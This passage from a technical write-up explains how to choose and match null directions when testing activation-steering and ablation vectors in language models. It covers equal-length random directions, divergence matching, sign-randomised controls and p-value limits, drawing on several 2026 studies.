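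Null directions, which should not carry the concept, help test whether an effect comes from a generic disturbance. The researcher steers with or ablates many of them and checks whether the tested vector has a larger effect. If it does, a generic disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The effect could still come from a confound, because a vector that captures only style would also have a larger effect than arbitrary directions on any score that responds to style.

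### When any push improves the score

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, steered three models that read chest X-rays. The task was to identify which of 624 images showed pneumonia, and 390 did. One vector was the difference of means between 30 statements that affirm pneumonia and 30 that deny it. It raised the F1 score of one model, MedGemma, from 0.576 to 0.868. But a vector computed from generic "yes" and "no" phrasing raised the score to 0.873.

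The researchers also steered with 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength. For another model, CheXOne, all three chosen vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones, even though the comparison favoured the chosen vectors. The researchers had picked the best of 45 combinations of layer and strength for each chosen vector, then applied the same settings to the random vectors.

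A random push can score well on F1 because a model that answers "yes" to every image has an F1 of 2·390/(2·390 + 234) ≈ 0.769. MedGemma was evidently answering "yes" too rarely, so a push toward "yes" could raise its F1 by almost 0.2 without helping it tell the images apart.

To correct for this, Farina and colleagues chose a separate decision threshold for each condition, using 100 other images. MedGemma then scored 0.891 without steering and 0.885–0.899 with it. The third model, NV-Reason, did improve, from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia statements and to 0.873 with a vector computed from X-rays. (Its score without steering is what it would get by always answering "yes".)

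### Why random directions are easy to beat

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. If we rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first entry of the random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero, and its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.016 in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

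This makes random directions a weak comparison. Suppose a vector's effect on some behaviour is proportional to its cosine with one particular direction. A vector with a cosine of 0.05 has only 0.25% of its squared length along that direction. But 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations above the average for random directions, so the vector would have a larger effect than about 999 in 1,000 of them.

The same arithmetic affects ablation. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ablated directions for 17 concepts in 29 models and measured how far apart texts with and without the concept remained at the final layer. Ablating the concept direction reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, while ablating a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio was about 2,550. But in a model of width d, a random direction shares about 1/d of its squared length with any fixed direction, so doubling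 the width roughly doubles the ratio. Henry therefore treats the ratio as descriptive rather than as an effect size.

A single random vector is an even weaker control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write stories with more or fewer events that change a relationship between characters. At the second-highest strength, steering raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 24 in the other. The control, one fixed random vector perpendicular to the tested one, also lowered the share. With only one control vector, we can't tell how much random vectors typically change the stories. Making it perpendicular added little, since a random vector would have been nearly perpendicular anyway.

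### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Researchers usually give the null directions the same length as the tested vector. But a model's output is far more sensitive to movement in some directions than in others. For a small step of size c along v, the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the step is approximately

κ ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the predictions respond to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times larger for the tested vector than for a random one of the same length, a step along the tested vector produces 100 times the divergence of an equal step along the random one. The tested vector might then outperform the random one just because it disrupts the model more. For a fair comparison, the random step has to be 10 times longer.

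The divergence should come from prompts unrelated to the behaviour, since matching it on the behaviour itself would remove part of the effect one wants to measure. If s is the behaviour score and g is its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest), the change in the score at a fixed divergence is approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

The factor √(2κ) is now the same for every direction, so directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour relative to how much they disturb everything else.

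The comparison must also intervene in the same number of places. Ablating the layers that Henry's method selects at first seemed to beat ablating a comparison layer in 94.5% of cases. But the method ablated 2.57 layers on average and the comparison only one, usually at a shallower depth. With one comparison layer at a similar depth for each selected layer, the win rate fell to 53.3%.

### Equal rank is not equal energy

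When researchers ablate a subspace instead of a single direction, they often compare the effect with that of ablating random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Khan and colleagues show why this comparison can mislead. They removed the seven-dimensional space spanned by their eight emotion vectors from the activations of two Qwen models and measured how well the models still classified sentiment.

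The perturbation energy is the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the original activation. Removing a random seven-dimensional space in a model with 896 dimensions should give a perturbation energy of 7/896 ≈ 0.78%, and the random spaces gave 0.77%. Removing the space of the raw emotion vectors gave 4.66%. In the larger model, the random spaces gave 0.35% and the emotion space gave 8.10%, about 23 times as much.

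To equalise them, Khan and colleagues removed only a fraction β of the emotion component:

h′ = h − β·QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion space. The energy is proportional to β², so reducing it from 4.66% to 0.77% requires a β of about √(0.77/4.66) ≈ 0.41. The larger model requires a β of about 0.21. They set β separately for each text and compared the result with 50 random spaces.

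On 600 tweets, removing the whole raw emotion space lowered accuracy more than removing a random space did, by 8.6 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.2 points in the larger one. At equal energy, these gaps shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points.

Testing the raw and cleaned emotion vectors on two models and two datasets gave eight comparisons. All four on tweets (TweetEval) were significant after a Holm correction for multiple tests, though two only barely (p = 0.042 and 0.048). None of the four on film reviews (SST-2) was significant, with extra losses of 0.15–0.66 points.

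The results don't establish that the emotion space matters for tweets but not for film reviews. In the larger model, the 95% interval for the extra loss from raw vectors runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points on tweets and from 0.1 to 1.1 points on reviews, so most of the reviews interval lies within the tweets interval. One point is six texts out of 600. If the difference is real, it may be because the emotion space contains 57–67% of the squared length of the tweets' sentiment direction but only 41–50% of the reviews'. Because the emotion space overlaps with the sentiment directions, Khan and colleagues don't claim that emotion, as opposed to sentiment in general, produced the effect.

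Scaling down the emotion removal means testing a much weaker intervention than the one of interest. The alternative is to remove more random directions. Removing about 42 in the smaller model, or 166 in the larger one, would take out as much energy as removing the whole raw emotion space.

### Closer comparisons

A null direction is a stronger comparison when it shares more properties with the tested vector but, ideally, still lacks the concept. The table lists the comparisons from weakest to strongest.

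| Null direction | Shared with the tested vector | What a win over it makes unlikely | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | length | any push of that length would do | nearly perpendicular, and may disturb the output less |
| Random within the leading PCs | length and high-variance directions | any push along natural variation would do | those PCs may contain the concept |
| Rebuilt with scrambled labels | texts and extraction procedure | any contrast computed from these texts would do | may point almost the same way as the tested vector |
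| Any of these, matched for output divergence | amount of disruption on unrelated prompts | the tested vector won by being more disruptive | the match holds only for the prompts used |

One can draw a direction within the leading k components by adding them with random weights and rescaling the sum. If those components contain a fraction o of v's squared length, the cosine between the sampled direction and v has a standard deviation of √(o/k). With o = 0.9 and k = 8, this is 0.34, more than 20 times the standard deviation for random directions in a 4,096-dimensional model.

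For matched pairs, scrambling the labels means flipping the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. Matching for output divergence only sets the strength of the intervention, so it works with any kind of null direction.

### The SteerCheck audit

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a difference-of-means vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They compared it with three of these kinds of null direction, drawing 320 of each. To match the directions for divergence, they adjusted the strength of each one until its divergence over 16 tokens on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They then measured how far steering at layer 28 moved the model from the unwanted answer toward the wanted one, averaged over 128 questions.

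The tested vector moved this score by 4.23. The table shows how the null directions compared, with p-values Holm-corrected over the three families. Luo and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.01 in advance.

| Null family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that beat the tested vector | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with it | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
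| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the leading eight PCs | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The vector therefore beat the random directions and the PC directions but not the sign-randomised ones, partly because some of the sign-randomised directions were too similar to the vector to provide a useful contrast. A quarter of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the tested vector, and the four that beat it had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93.

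The PC directions also overlapped with the vector. By the formula √(o/k), a spread of 0.338 over eight components implies that these components contain about 90% of the vector's squared length.

Luo and colleagues also compared the directions on the questions where steering worked worst, using the seventh-smallest change among the 128. The tested vector failed this part of the test against all three families, and it did worse than almost all of the random directions. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how sensitive this part of the test is.

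### What scrambling the labels keeps

A sign-randomised vector averages zero over many draws, so one might expect it to have little to do with v. But each draw is rescaled before use, and what matters is then its direction. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, n the number of pairs and u the unit vector along v. The part of a sign-randomised vector along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The vector's length is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n and gives the approximate spread of the cosine:

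A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

Because √n cancels, collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the overlap. For the audited vector, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. Luo and colleagues then computed A for 21 sets of activations, from three collections of pairs at seven layers each. A predicted the simulated spread well (correlation 0.98), and the spread was never below 0.44.

If every pair had the same difference, every sign-randomised vector would point along v or opposite to it. After rescaling, half of the null directions would be v itself, so a perfectly consistent vector could never beat them. Better data, with more closely matched pairs, increases this overlap. In the toy model, A is 0.51 when concept texts are paired with unrelated neutral texts, and 0.80 when the members of each pair have a correlation of 0.9 on every axis.

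The earlier shuffling test for detectors avoids this problem because it compares the vectors' lengths. Rescaling every direction to the same strength removes that evidence.

Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the sign-randomised test is invalid. Its p-value is correct if, without the concept, either member of a pair was equally likely to be the positive one. But the overlap limits what the test can distinguish, so failing it is weak evidence that a vector is unspecific.

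Passing the test would not have ruled out a confound either, because the positive answers in the construction texts always began with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes". Flipping a pair's sign reverses both the opening word and the attitude, so the control can't separate them.

### Many directions have most of the effect

Luo and colleagues also used the 960 directions to see how the effect changes with cosine. Each figure below is the average effect of a group of directions with similar cosines, as a share of the tested vector's effect.

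| Average cosine with the tested vector | −0.88 | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its effect | −80% | −17% | 29% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 to the tested vector shares 9% of its squared length with that vector but had 73% of the vector's effect. A large effect is therefore poor evidence that a direction is the right one. Braun and colleagues found the same when vectors that barely overlapped steered about equally well. The curve is descriptive because the groups mix three kinds of null direction. It also comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

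On average, the random directions produced 26.5% of the tested vector's effect, although they were almost perpendicular to it. A generic disturbance at this strength evidently pushes the model toward the wanted answer. The tested vector did more than that, because adding it with its sign reversed changed the score by −3.90. If E(v) is the effect of adding v, the half-sum (E(v) + E(−v))/2 measures the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the sign, and the half-difference (E(v) − E(−v))/2 measures the part that reverses with it. Here the half-sum is 0.17 and the half-difference is 4.07.

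### Checking the test itself

A failed test is weak evidence against a vector unless a good vector could have passed. To check this, Luo and colleagues built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 reliably exceeded the 95th percentile of all three null families, but directions with a cosine of 0.15, about the same as the tested vector's, did not. The audit may therefore have been too insensitive to detect a vector as weakly aligned with the gradient as the one tested.

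A newly planned experiment used 512 test items, 999 directions per family and a slightly different way of scrambling the signs. A vector for switching from English to French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek. None of these three passes held when the assumption that both signs are equally likely was relaxed slightly.

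The most informative check of what the vector represents compared two kinds of prompts and used no null directions. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A truthfulness vector should improve answers to the first without worsening answers to the second. They scored the two models' answers in two ways, and for every combination of model and scoring method, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests a tendency to contradict the user that prompts with mistaken users alone would not have revealed.

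The results also depend on the outcome measure. The one good result was in Qwen, on the scores for complete answer choices. But when three people rated freely written answers, steering increased the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by less than 2 in Qwen. It did not clearly harm either model's answers to users who were right.

### A study of 109 steering settings

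Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports a much more favourable result. Raj computed differences of means for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj fixed 109 combinations of layer, strength and direction of steering using validation data, then tested them on new questions. On average, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points.

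Each setting had 20 null directions from each of three families: random directions of equal length, vectors rebuilt with scrambled labels, and random directions matched for divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. All three families had average effects of less than half a percentage point. The table shows how often the tested vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null effects.

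| Null family | Share of the 109 settings | Lowest share in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 96% | 91% |
| Scrambled labels | 72% | 53% |
| Random, matched for divergence | 84% | 80% |

Matching the control directions for divergence lowered the success rate by 12 points, so some of the wins over equal-length directions probably came from disrupting the model more. Directions computed from scrambled labels were the hardest to beat, as in *SteerCheck*.

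### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Raj emphasises the average effects of null vectors, but for scrambled-label vectors this average is near zero almost by construction. Each vector is as likely as its exact opposite, so their effects largely cancel, even if half of the vectors are close copies of v. The percentiles are more informative than the average, and they show that scrambled-label vectors often had nearly as large an effect as the tested vector, or a larger one.

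Averaging can also hide a generic disturbance in Raj's data, because the 109 settings include steering both toward and away from each behaviour. A disturbance that always favours the same answer helps steering one way and hurts it the other. Luo and colleagues measured steering only one way, and the disturbance was clearly visible.

The criteria also differ. In *SteerCheck*, the vector beat 316 of 320 sign-randomised directions (98.75%) but failed because Luo and colleagues required a corrected p-value below 0.01. It would have passed against all three families by Raj's criterion.

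The radiology result reflects the outcome measure more than the vectors. A score that depends on a fixed threshold can jump when an intervention makes one answer more likely for every image. Raj instead measured a change in probability and scored the tested vectors on questions with a known intended answer. Khan and colleagues found small effects partly because matching left only a fraction of the original intervention in place.

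Together, the studies provide evidence that difference-of-means vectors usually affect behaviour more than arbitrary directions do. They provide much less evidence that a given vector is better than others computed from the same texts. Comparing a vector with any of these null directions cannot show that it represents the intended concept.

### How many null directions are enough

Suppose that k of B null directions have an effect at least as large as the tested vector's. The p-value is

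p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the tested vector itself. If it were no different from the null directions, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Even when it ranks above every null direction, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1).

Testing against several families of null directions requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With three families, the Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. If the tested vector beats all B null directions in each family, each corrected p-value is 3/(B + 1).

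| Null directions per family | Smallest p-value | Smallest after Holm, three families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 299 | 0.0033 | 0.010 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

With 100 directions per family, no vector can reach a corrected p-value of 0.01, however strong its effect. Luo and colleagues noticed this after a first run with 100 and increased the number to 320. In the sign-randomised comparison, four of the 320 draws beat the tested vector, two more than the 0.01 threshold allows (3/321 ≈ 0.0093).

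With 20 null directions, the usual interpolation places the 97.5th percentile between the two largest values. A vector no different from the null directions would exceed it between 1/21 and 2/21 of the time, or about 5–10%, instead of 2.5%, so Raj treats these comparisons as descriptive.

Testing a few random directions per setting can still give strong evidence if there are many settings. Henry used ten random directions for each pair of a concept and a model, so no single pair could reach a p-value below 0.09. But the concept direction beat all ten in all 472 pairs, whereas chance alone would produce this result in about 43.

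Drawing more directions doesn't fix a poor null family. If 1.2% of sign-randomised directions beat the tested vector because they are near-copies of it, the uncorrected p-value will settle at about 0.012 as the number of draws, B, grows. Too few test questions also limit how precisely each effect can be measured, however many directions are drawn.

### What an intervention test should report

1. **The size of the push.** Give its length relative to a typical activation, or the energy removed by an ablation, and the output divergence on unrelated prompts. Give the same figures for the null directions, and list the layers and tokens involved.
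2. **The search for settings.** State how many layers and strengths the researchers tried and on which data. If the null directions did not go through the same search, say so.
3. **The whole null distribution.** Report the number of directions in each family and the spread of their effects, because an average near zero can conceal strong individual effects.
4. **The overlap with the tested vector.** Report the cosines of the null directions with v, and A for scrambled labels. Both need only stored activations, with no further runs of the model.
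5. **Both signs.** Steering with −v should have the opposite effect. In Raj's test of freely written answers, steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.
6. **A vector for the suspected confound.** Steer with it at the same divergence. In the toy model, this would be the style vector (0, 4, 0). The radiology study included such a vector, computed from "yes" and "no" phrasing, but chose its strength by F1 score instead of matching divergence.
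7. **Cases that separate the concept from the confound.** The prompts with mistaken and correct users are an example. Report the two groups separately.
8. **Side effects.** Measure other behaviours directly, since the cosine between two of Raj's vectors said almost nothing about how strongly steering one behaviour affected the other. Raj also chose settings to protect three benchmarks, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points, and accuracy on a mathematics test outside that set still fell by 10 points on average.
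9. **A positive control.** Run the same test on a vector that should pass, such as one for switching languages. If that vector fails too, the test is probably too insensitive for a negative result to mean much.
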